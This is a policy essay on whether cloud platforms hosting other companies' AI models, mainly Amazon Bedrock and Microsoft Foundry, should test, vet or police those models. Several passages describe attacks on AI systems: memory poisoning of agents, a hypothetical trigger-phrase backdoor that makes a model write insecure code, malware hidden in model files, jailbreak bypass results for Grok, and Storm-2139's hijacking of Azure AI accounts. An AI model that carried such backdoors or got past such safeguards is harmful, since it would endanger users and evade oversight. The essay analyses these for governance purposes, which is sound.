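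A simpler worry is that the seller profits from trusting the developer. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its investment in Anthropic is $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more if certain commercial targets are met, according to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites Amazon's April 2026 announcement. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS in the next ten years. Amazon therefore gains when Claude sells, and would lose money by delaying it. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, has also said that the industry and Western countries should not "overly constrain model production".

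Amazon has at times described responsibility more broadly. In a July 2024 opinion piece, it wrote that "all companies building, using, or leveraging AI must commit to its responsible deployment". That description surely covers a company that sells access to Claude, although Amazon's example, an invisible watermark on generated images, came from one of its own tools.

A defender of the developer's duty could accept this objection and reply that Amazon's profits don't make Anthropic's tests any worse, and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic would give it a reason to be lenient if it had to inspect Claude itself. This reply has some force against making Amazon the judge of Anthropic's models. It has less force for a DeepSeek model, because Amazon has no such stake in it, and the developer's own promises are also weakest there.

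## The case for giving platforms duties of their own

Amazon can take a DeepSeek model off Bedrock whether or not DeepSeek agrees. If researchers found that the model gave usable advice on making a nerve agent, DeepSeek might ignore them while Amazon kept running the model on its own servers and charging for the answers. Cases like this are the basis of the argument for platform duties, which holds that a company should be responsible for a harm if it can prevent it and earns money from the service that makes it possible.

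Platforms also choose what they sell. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* lists about a dozen outside companies whose models Bedrock offers or will soon offer. AWS picks these companies, decides when each model appears, and writes the terms that customers accept. Its control has limits, since Anthropic decides who may use the Mythos models. But Anthropic has that power only because Amazon agreed to sell the models on those terms, and Amazon could ask for conditions of its own.

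It could also find time to check a model before listing it. Customers want new models "as quickly as possible after they're released", according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, and AWS presents speed as one of Bedrock's attractions. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, AWS published its own announcement within minutes. That takes preparation, so AWS presumably knew a good deal about the models before the public did.

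Developers know their own models best, which is a strong reason to leave testing to them, but that knowledge doesn't extend to what the platform adds. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes platform services that can combine other companies' models with fine-tuning, memory, and tools for coordinating several agents. Microsoft writes that risk increasingly depends on how models, tools and systems fit together, and that evaluating models one at a time is less effective at finding it. For instance, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory that the agent acts on days later. Anthropic can test how Claude handles a planted instruction, but it did not build Foundry's memory service and cannot try every way of connecting the two. Microsoft is much better placed to test how they work together.

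### The wording of the Seoul commitments

Both companies accepted a set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Amazon calls its framework consistent with those commitments, and Microsoft writes that its own "has its genesis" in them. If the commitments cover hosted models, each framework falls short of a promise its company has already made.

Parts of the text do support that reading. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies promise to manage risks when "developing and deploying" frontier AI. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The "or" means that a company could break the promise by deploying a model it did not develop. The text also defines frontier AI by what a model can do, without mentioning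 who trained it.

The word "system" may help more. On Bedrock, Claude comes with AWS's access controls, abuse detection and optional filters. One could fairly call that combination Amazon's system, even though the model is Anthropic's. In its 2023 submission for the AI Safety Summit in Britain, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon already called itself a deployer of AI as well as a developer.

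The difficulty is the word "their". The companies undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, and to assess the risks of "their" models or systems. The promise not to deploy "a model or system" comes right after a sentence about "their systems and models", so it most naturally refers to the company's own. The text never defines "deploy", which might mean releasing a model to the public, running it on a server, or building it into a product. Some of the measures, such as protecting unreleased weights, also suit a developer much better than a platform that hosts other companies' models.

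Official accounts of the agreement don't settle whether it covers models that companies host but did not train. A UK government press release said companies had committed not to develop or deploy "AI models" whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. That wording isn't limited to the companies' own models, but a press release is weak evidence of what they agreed. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) recognises the particular responsibility of organisations "developing and deploying" frontier AI, which leaves the same question open.

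The Seoul text therefore allows the wider reading without requiring it, so it would be unfair to accuse Microsoft or Amazon of breaking their commitments. But the narrow reading leaves a gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Cohere and Mistral AI all signed, so each has made promises about its own models. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original sixteen signatories. If "deploy" does not cover platforms, Amazon can sell a DeepSeek model in Bedrock without any of the original signatories having promised anything about it.

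### Duties the platforms already accept

Amazon's 2023 submission covered fewer models when it discussed release testing than when it discussed misuse. When the British government asked how it decided whether a model was safe to release, Amazon described tests of its own Titan models, the predecessors of Nova. When asked about misuse, Amazon answered for Bedrock as a whole. It said it could suspend customers who broke Amazon's policies or those of an outside developer, and that it might give developers combined, anonymous figures from its classifiers.

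AWS also prohibits customers from bypassing the safety filters built into Bedrock or any model on it, according to ConductAtlas's copy of its terms. So it is already willing to enforce safeguards that other companies designed, but it hasn't accepted a duty to check whether they are good enough.

Microsoft's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard appears to apply to a hosted Claude model mainly through Foundry, the platform Microsoft built, because Claude is neither a Microsoft model nor one of the third-party applications covered in the Standard's deployment chapter. The core requirements for a platform begin with a duty to "know" the technology, which includes identifying abilities or uses that need further assessment. It is hard to see how Microsoft could know Foundry in that sense without knowing what the strongest models on it can do. But the examples Microsoft gives of its model reviews are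 its own MAI and Fara models.

### Kettles and app stores

A shop that sells electric kettles buys from manufacturers that have had them tested, passes on the instructions, and stops selling a kettle if it learns of a fault. A platform could do much the same. Microsoft could require test results from every developer of a highly capable model before listing it, without needing a weapons laboratory of its own. It could also withdraw a faulty product more effectively than the shop can, because kettles stay in customers' kitchens after a recall, whereas a model that runs only on Microsoft's servers stops working for all Foundry customers when Microsoft switches it off.

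The comparison fails because a fault is harder to identify in an AI model than in a kettle. Engineers agree on how to test a kettle, and the shop can look for a mark showing that it passed, but AI has no equivalent mark for dangerous abilities. A faulty kettle also hurts the person who bought it, who will complain. When a model helps a customer write malware, the customer is satisfied and the victims are strangers who may never learn which model was involved. A platform that waited for complaints, as a shop often can, would miss the most serious cases.

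App stores seem a closer comparison, because the store keeps a relationship with both the developer and the buyer after the sale. Apple reviews apps before listing them, sets rules for developers, takes a share of many sales, and can remove an app later. Microsoft and Amazon have similar powers over the models they sell. Microsoft also scans prominent hosted models for malware and tampering, much as an app store checks apps.

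But a reviewer can see which permissions an app requests, and the phone's operating system restricts what the app can reach. A model's ability to help with a weapon may show up only after skilled testers have spent weeks trying to draw it out, and phone permissions would not prevent the resulting harm. App-store review is therefore a good precedent for the power to refuse a product, but a poor one for the testing needed to justify a refusal.

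### Sites that share models

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He called the new model GPT-4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where researchers and companies share AI models, and anyone could download it or try it in a web page.

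Gorwa and Veale (2023) describe Hugging Face's response in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the web demonstration and the one-click deployment. The company had no content policy for such a case. After more discussion, its staff blocked access to the model altogether.

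The episode supports the argument for platform duties because the developer was causing the trouble and only the host could act. Delangue's first proposal, switching off the demonstration, would not have stopped an expert, but it would have put off many people without the skill to run a model themselves. The same reasoning answers the common objection that delisting open-weight models is pointless because anyone can download the weights. Under its framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including open-weight models, which gives the objection some weight. But even after downloading a very large model, most people would have to rent powerful machines to run it, quite possibly from Microsoft or Amazon, and a ready-made service spares them the trouble.

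Gorwa and Veale define a model marketplace as a service to which users can upload models. Their definition leaves out companies that offer a closed set, such as Amazon with Bedrock. Hugging Face held more than 300,000 collections of model files in August 2023, and its staff could not have studied each one. Foundry's catalogue is far smaller, and only a few of its models are near the frontier. A host that receives uploads from strangers can reasonably say that it acts when somebody reports a problem, but a platform that selects its models and signs contracts with many of the suppliers has less excuse for waiting.

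The two kinds of service do share a problem. Gorwa and Veale point out that a marketplace operator may not see a model's training data, and so may discover harmful content in the model only after many people are using it. They also stress that people can use models in ways that neither the developer nor the host intended. Microsoft has faced this with GitHub, its site for sharing software, which has had to write policies on hacking tools that both defenders and criminals use.

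### Published criticism

Outside assessors have mostly judged the safety frameworks as promises that companies make about their own models, which is also how the companies present them. METR describes the twelve policies it compares as commitments by developers. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, covers what Amazon discloses about Nova as its developer. This approach is reasonable for comparing AI developers, but Amazon's results in such comparisons don't reflect what it knows about DeepSeek.

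The omission of hosted models has therefore received little direct criticism. It deserves more, at least in Amazon's case, because Amazon's framework leaves out many strong models that the company offers customers. If raters added one question, such as what evidence a company requires before it lists another company's frontier model, both platforms would have a reason to publish an answer.

Some customers have pushed in the opposite direction. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* (June 2026), the security research firm Securosis attacks the data terms on which AWS launched Claude Fable 5, arguing that Bedrock's entire value was its neutral position between companies and model developers. A platform that inspects use more closely may be safer for the public but less attractive to a bank that does not want its text inspected. Duties to examine a model before listing it avoid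 most of this conflict because they involve no customer text.

### Duplication, competition and private power

A platform should have to make sure that somebody competent has tested a model, and to run or commission the tests itself only when nobody has. The most practical objection to platform duties is that platforms would repeat the developers' tests, but that applies only to a duty to rerun them all. Under the narrower duty, Amazon would have little to add for a Claude model with thorough published results, and a lot to do for a DeepSeek model without them. Testing what the platform adds, such as memory and tools, wouldn't duplicate anything.

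Even this version could hurt small developers. Anthropic already writes a long report on dangerous abilities, but a start-up might be unable to afford one and lose its place on the platform. Customers would then have fewer models to choose from, and the largest developers would face less competition. Limiting the duty to models near the frontier would remove much of the problem. A screen like the one in Microsoft's framework would exempt most of Foundry's catalogue. A small developer with a very strong model would still have to pay for tests, but such a model is no less dangerous because its developer is small.

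The objection about private power is harder to answer. Microsoft and Amazon sell models of their own, so a duty to examine hosted models would require them to judge their competitors' products. A platform could demand more evidence from a rival than from a developer in which it has invested, and justify the difference on safety grounds. Hugging Face decided what to do about GPT-4chan without a written policy for such cases. That did little harm because the model was a prank, but it would be a poor way to treat a company's main product. Microsoft and Amazon could reduce the danger by publishing one standard for hosted and first-party models, giving reasons for each refusal, and letting an outside evaluator review disputed ones. A developer that lost such a dispute could still sell its model directly, but it would lose the customers who buy only through their cloud provider.

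## The case for using platforms to enforce safety rules

A government could write the safety rules and require Microsoft and Amazon to apply them, so that the two companies do not decide alone which of their rivals' models are safe to sell. A government would struggle to inspect every company that trains a model and every customer that uses one, but only a few companies run the large data centres that most of them depend on. Those companies also have offices, staff and contracts within the government's jurisdiction. Amazon would have to obey an American order to stop selling DeepSeek's models, even if DeepSeek ignored an order to test them more carefully.

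### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for "compute providers", the companies that supply computing power for AI. Governments already give other private companies similar duties. Airlines must check who their passengers are and refuse to carry some of them, and banks must verify their customers, keep records and act against money laundering.

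Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect model weights and other valuable data from theft. As record keepers, they would store information on who uses how much computing, most of which they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether those customers' activities match what they have told regulators. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off computing for customers who break the rules, sometimes on evidence from the police or intelligence agencies.

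The scheme would supplement the rules for developers. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for a provider to cut off a customer's account, since providers already do so. They did not think a provider could yet cut off a particular model, because a company that rents out bare machines cannot tell which model is running on them without looking at the customer's code or data.

On Bedrock that difficulty mostly disappears, since Amazon put the models there and knows which one answers each request. Heim and colleagues nevertheless left services that offer ready-made models out of their proposal, though they noted in a footnote that the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate such services. Applying the scheme to hosted models therefore extends their argument and loses some of the features that made the original attractive.

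### Training runs and finished models

Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with the training of frontier models. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few companies attempt training on that scale, and a compute provider can probably recognise it from power use and the traffic between machines, without reading the customer's data. A developer would also find it hard to hide such a run by splitting it among providers. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold sits just above current models, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it.

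Harmful use of a finished model leaves no such trace. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. On that estimate, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, or two trillionths of the reporting threshold. Advice on writing malware takes no more computing than a summary of a claims letter. A platform can tell them apart only by examining the text or the pattern of requests, and it has to do this for a great many customers. Heim and colleagues could argue that their scheme would intrude on few people because it concerned a small number of large companies, but that argument does not apply to a scheme that covers everyone who uses Claude on Bedrock.

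A government could avoid this problem by regulating only which models a platform may sell. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that refuses to run an unlicensed model. Such a rule would affect developers abroad without anyone having to inspect customers, and platforms would no longer have discretion to judge their competitors. But it would require a public standard for dangerous abilities and someone competent to apply it.

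### Checking the customer

Rules about customers would require more of the platform. Suppose a security company wants to use a hosted model with strong hacking abilities to search its clients' software for flaws. The platform would first establish who the company is and who owns it, much as a bank does before opening an account.

It would then set the company's level of access based on a purpose it had verified. For example, the company could show contracts in which its clients agree to the tests and get a version of the model that answers detailed questions about attacks, while a customer that showed nothing would get a version that refuses to answer them. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to verified users, but under this approach the government would set the conditions and every seller would have to apply them.

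While the company used the model, the platform would look for signs of a breach, such as attempts to attack a system that belongs to none of the company's clients. How much it could notice would depend on the text it keeps. If it found something, it could slow the company's access or stop one task while it investigated, as a bank might hold a suspicious payment. It could suspend the account if it confirmed a breach. Heim and colleagues would let customers appeal and correct what they had done wrong.

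Finally, the platform would report the breach. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers should generally keep their records to themselves and tell the authorities only when they reasonably suspect a violation or the law requires it. For hosted models, a report would also let the government warn other platforms before the suspended customer opened an account elsewhere.

Cloud companies routinely identify and suspend customers. Verifying a customer's purpose is harder, because documents can show that a security company has clients but not how it will use a model's answers. These extra checks would make sense for a few models with unusually dangerous abilities, but would waste time if they applied to an insurer summarising letters.

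### American rules on identifying customers

The US government tried to make the first of these steps compulsory in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), drawing on an order from January 2021 as well as Biden's. According to the National Law Review, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify their customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict access for certain foreign customers or whole countries.

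The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Someone who rents a server from AWS and loads DeepSeek's weights onto it would clearly fall under this definition. Someone who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock probably would not, because Amazon has already chosen the software, though this is arguable because the definition also mentioned managed services. AWS sells both through the same kind of account, so identity checks for one service could have covered many users of the other.

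Cloud companies and their allies disliked the plan. Some told the department that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would be ineffective and would weaken American cloud companies against their competitors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the department go ahead only with customer identification for the time being, since it still had to work out which AI models counted as dangerous.

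Akin expected a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from that March, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

The department has since addressed the subject again through its export controls on AI chips. In January 2026 it published conditions in the Federal Register for sales of certain chips to China, requiring buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. In November it went further with a rule on remote access. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the department announced the rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect.

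The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide computing above a set limit to companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule may also count a customer in an allied country if that customer trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

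Suppliers have to ask data centres about their customers, and if a centre won't answer, the government presumes the supplier knows of a violation. A data centre that already serves restricted companies above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule has no exception for centres that American companies operate, so it can apply to Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres abroad.

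WilmerHale also doubts whether the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when the department issued its rule.

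The November rule requires companies that run or supply computers to find out who uses them. This is the first step of the scheme described above, backed by a government's power to refuse. But the rule sorts customers by nationality and by how much computing they use. A Chinese retailer with a very large chatbot could need a licensed data centre, while the rule would not cover a criminal in Ohio who spends $50 on hacking advice.

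### Storm-2139

Microsoft has already used some of the powers that a government would want to use. In July 2024, according to teiss, it discovered that a group was misusing its Azure OpenAI service and revoked the group's access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' publicly exposed login credentials, entered the accounts, altered what the AI services could do, and sold access to other people. They also supplied instructions for making prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities.

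In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed the company to seize a website the group relied on. After the court papers became public in January, some members blamed each other, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere.

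OpenAI trained the models, but Microsoft could close the accounts and take the group to court. The case also shows the limits of identity checks, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers who would have passed them. A platform would have had to notice that someone else was using the accounts. There was also evidence that the group had targeted Bedrock, Google's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing access to Azure may not have stopped it. Microsoft took quarrels among the group's members as a sign that its lawsuit was deterring them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end.

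### The Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with two Israeli and Palestinian news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians on Azure. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, disabled a set of services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

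Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, such as protecting the country against cyberattacks. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. An outside law firm finished the review in 2026 with much the same findings, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing contracts with security agencies.

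This dispute was mostly about storage, but it tested the same powers that a dispute about a hosted model would. Microsoft suspended the services seven weeks after the Guardian's report, and it needed the report to know where to look. Its investigators read the company's own accounts, emails and other business records but not the ministry's data. Smith thanked the Guardian for information from outside sources that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy promises.

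The delay seems to have mattered. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment.

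Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it chooses which products to offer. A supporter of public rules could reply that a customer Microsoft refuses can go to Amazon unless the same rule binds both companies. But here the customer was part of the government of a close U.S. ally. If Microsoft had enforced only the U.S. government's rules, it might well have kept the account open.

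### Where suspended users could go

A customer who loses access to Claude on Bedrock could try Anthropic's own service, so a rule for platforms would need to bind developers that sell directly as well. This fits Heim and colleagues' plan to supplement the regulation of developers, but it reduces the saving in work that makes platforms attractive to regulators. A national law could also cover smaller hosts in the same country but not foreign ones, and Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, dangerous projects will move to places with less scrutiny.

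Suspended users could also turn to open-weight models. If they rented machines to run one, the provider would again have difficulty telling which model they were using. Platform enforcement can therefore only make misuse of these models slower and more expensive. It could work much better for a model whose developer keeps the weights private, as long as every company that sells access follows the same rules and protects its customers' credentials.

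### Who watches the platform

A government that relies on Amazon's reports has to trust Amazon to make them. Heim and colleagues point out that a compute provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to join it in false reporting, and they cite Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic as examples. They were writing about training runs. With hosted models, the platform may instead be tempted to overlook misuse, since it loses a customer by reporting it and might embarrass a developer in which it has invested.

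They would answer this with outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for the providers themselves. The Israeli case suggests how much a regulator might need these measures. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. An outside regulator would normally know less than headquarters does.

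Public rules would limit a platform's freedom to favour its own models, but they would also give the government influence over any business that depends on the platform. A company that lost its AWS account might lose its records and website along with Claude. A narrow power to suspend access to one model, with an explanation and a prompt appeal, would reduce the damage from a mistake and make it harder for officials to use a safety rule against a customer they disliked for other reasons.

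### Privacy and foreign customers

The 2024 identification rule showed how quickly such schemes collect personal data. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to ask even American users for proof of their status to identify the foreign ones. For foreigners, providers would store payment details, phone numbers, and the IP address and time of each connection. The group also argued that the duty to report foreigners who trained certain models would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from handing over such details without a subpoena or other legal process.

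A rule limited to the few most dangerous hosted models would avoid much of this, since most customers would never need to identify themselves beyond what billing requires. Customers of those models would still have to accept that someone might examine their use and report it to the authorities.

Foreign customers have an extra reason to worry about which authorities might receive their information. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They also note that Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans' privacy well enough. A French hospital could reasonably hesitate to use a model on Azure if a mistaken suspicion might lead Microsoft to send its details to the US government.

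Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer to the government of the allied country where it is based. A French regulator would then handle the hospital's case under French law. This seems the best available answer for close allies, though it depends on agreements that take years to negotiate. Other governments might prefer to have the computers in their own countries. Heim and colleagues found that India, Japan and the United Kingdom were already exploring ways to build more computing capacity of their own. American platforms can no longer switch off models that move to such systems.

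## Whether a platform can judge a model before listing it

A duty to refuse dangerous models, whether voluntary or imposed by a government, is useful only if the platform can recognise such models before customers start using them. A new model can be dangerous in two ways. Its files may contain malicious software that harms whoever runs them, or the model may help a customer harm somebody else even if its files are clean. Microsoft checks for both problems, but it does not check the same set of models for each.

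### Checks on the software

An attacker can hide malware in a model because models come as files, and some file formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. Before releasing its "highest-visibility models", Microsoft runs four scans, which look for malicious code, known and previously unknown vulnerabilities, backdoors that run commands or contact outside computers, and signs that someone has tampered with the model's internal layers. Each model's page in the catalogue, called a model card, shows whether Microsoft has scanned it.

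Microsoft went further with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Microsoft's experts examined the source code, and its red teams attacked the model to find weaknesses. Microsoft admits that no scan can detect everything. It advises customers to rely partly on intermediaries such as Microsoft, but above all on their trust in the developer.

These checks would help the insurer from the earlier examples if someone had altered a model to send claims letters to an outside server. They would not reveal whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, because that knowledge is stored in ordinary weights. They would probably also miss a model whose developer had trained it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared in a request, because the model contacts no outside computer and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to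 try it.

Microsoft also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Mastermind, an outside auditor, issued it for Azure AI Foundry Models and other products. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages AI risks across the service, so it is not a judgement on any particular model.

### Which models Microsoft evaluates

Microsoft writes in its documentation that it has assessed the models "sold directly by Azure" against its responsible AI standards. All other models, including Anthropic's and the open ones from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

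Microsoft therefore evaluates Grok but not Claude, although Claude is among the most capable models in the catalogue. Its choice of which models to evaluate depends on the commercial arrangement rather than on how dangerous a model is. Microsoft's statement may be partly a legal disclaimer, since it refers to the company's product terms, and Microsoft may know more about Claude than it implies. The missing evaluations matter most for capable models whose developers publish no tests of their own.

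Whether a platform evaluates a model can depend on how the customer gets the weights. Microsoft evaluates a DeepSeek model that it sells directly, but a customer could run a copy from Hugging Face on rented machines without that evaluation applying to it. Weights that customers import into Bedrock are never listed. AWS could test them only after the customer uploads them, and by then the customer already has a copy to run elsewhere.

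When AWS assures customers about the models it selects for Bedrock, it relies on the safety mechanisms that developers build into them. Neither that assurance nor Amazon's framework is a test that a developer's model must pass before it reaches customers.

| Microsoft's check | Models it applies to | Would it reveal help with weapons or hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and tampering | The most prominent models | No |
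| Source code review and red teaming | Especially prominent models, such as DeepSeek R1 | Only if the red team looks for it |
| Responsible AI evaluation | Models that Azure sells directly | Partly, by showing how easily users get past refusals |
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | None individually | No |

Microsoft could not examine its whole catalogue closely. It says its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, across the company's work in general. At 100 a year, the team would need 19 years to examine each of Foundry's 1,900 models once. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, with the help of a central testing platform. Most of the reviews must be fairly light at that speed. Reserving the deepest checks for a few models is sensible, but prominence is a poor way to choose them,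 since a little-known model could be better at hacking than a famous one.

### DeepSeek R1

Microsoft listed DeepSeek's R1 on Wednesday 29 January 2025, according to China Daily (2025). *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) noted that DeepSeek had released the model only days before. Tom Warren of The Verge later reported, in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025), that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to test and deploy R1 quickly. Warren called the speed unusual for a new model on Azure and said it set a new standard within the company.

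Microsoft said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that R1 had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews. It gave no results and did not say what result would have kept R1 out of the catalogue. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default but let customers opt out.

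Microsoft's model card, *DeepSeek R1*, reports that the company and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models", meaning that R1 appears to have had less training to make its behaviour safe. The announcement described how hard Microsoft had tested the model but not how the model had done, so someone who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that R1 had done well.

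Microsoft had a reasonable case for listing R1 anyway. Anyone could already download the weights, and a filtered copy on Azure is safer than an unfiltered copy elsewhere. But letting customers remove the filter weakens that case, because those most likely to remove it include some of the people it was meant to stop.

In June 2025 Microsoft added an updated version, R1-0528, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* carries the same warning. Moneypenny (2025) nevertheless reported fourfold growth in deployments compared with R1 in less than 36 hours, in the Microsoft blog post *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*.

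AWS also offered models from the R1 family. It could examine them before listing them in Bedrock's marketplace, but it could not do so before customers imported the weights themselves.

### Grok

On 19 May 2025, the first day of its Build conference for software developers, Microsoft began offering Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk appeared during Nadella's speech. The model was free to try until early June (Microsoft, 2025). Warren reported that Nadella had pushed for this listing too.

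The next model, Grok 4, took longer. xAI released it on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. A week later Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had published no safety tests for Grok 4, even though it had accepted the Seoul commitments. Microsoft therefore had little public evidence from xAI to rely on.

According to Warren, the chatbot's posts alarmed people inside Microsoft just as the company was preparing to list Grok 4. Its red teams tested the model throughout July, and a single unnamed source described some of their early reports as "very ugly". By early August Microsoft was planning a private preview for a handful of customers. The company would not comment through a named spokesperson.

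Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but it did not open Grok 4 to all customers until September, at least seven weeks after xAI released it. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirms that a private preview came first. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design" and had tested the model's safety. It turned on the content filter by default, included the filter's cost in the model's price, and warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

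Grok 4 still fell short of the other models after the extra time. Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4* (2025), reports a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also says Grok 4 may be more likely than other models to produce explicit content. The card refers customers to xAI's own model card, so the developer had published some documentation by then. It is unclear whether that was related to Microsoft's delay.

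Microsoft has reported much the same about later Grok models and has tightened the conditions for using them:

| Model | Status on Foundry | Microsoft's finding | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Open to all from September 2025; full release February 2026 | Less aligned than other models Azure sells directly | Filter on by default; customers "should" use it and add safety messages |
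| Grok 4.1 Fast | Preview from February 2026 | Less safe than those models | A safety prompt from Microsoft that customers cannot disable |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Full release | Less safe, with far more successful bypasses | Customers must use the filter and safety messages |
| Grok 4.3 | Preview | Less safe, with far more successful bypasses | Customers must use the filter and safety messages |

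A safety message is a standing instruction sent with each prompt, such as an order to refuse requests for violent content. If the insurer writes one for its claims tool, it restrains the clerks who use the tool. It doesn't restrain a customer who wants harmful answers, because that customer writes the message. Customers can't remove Microsoft's safety prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast, so the older model had better protection, at least against a customer who intends harm.

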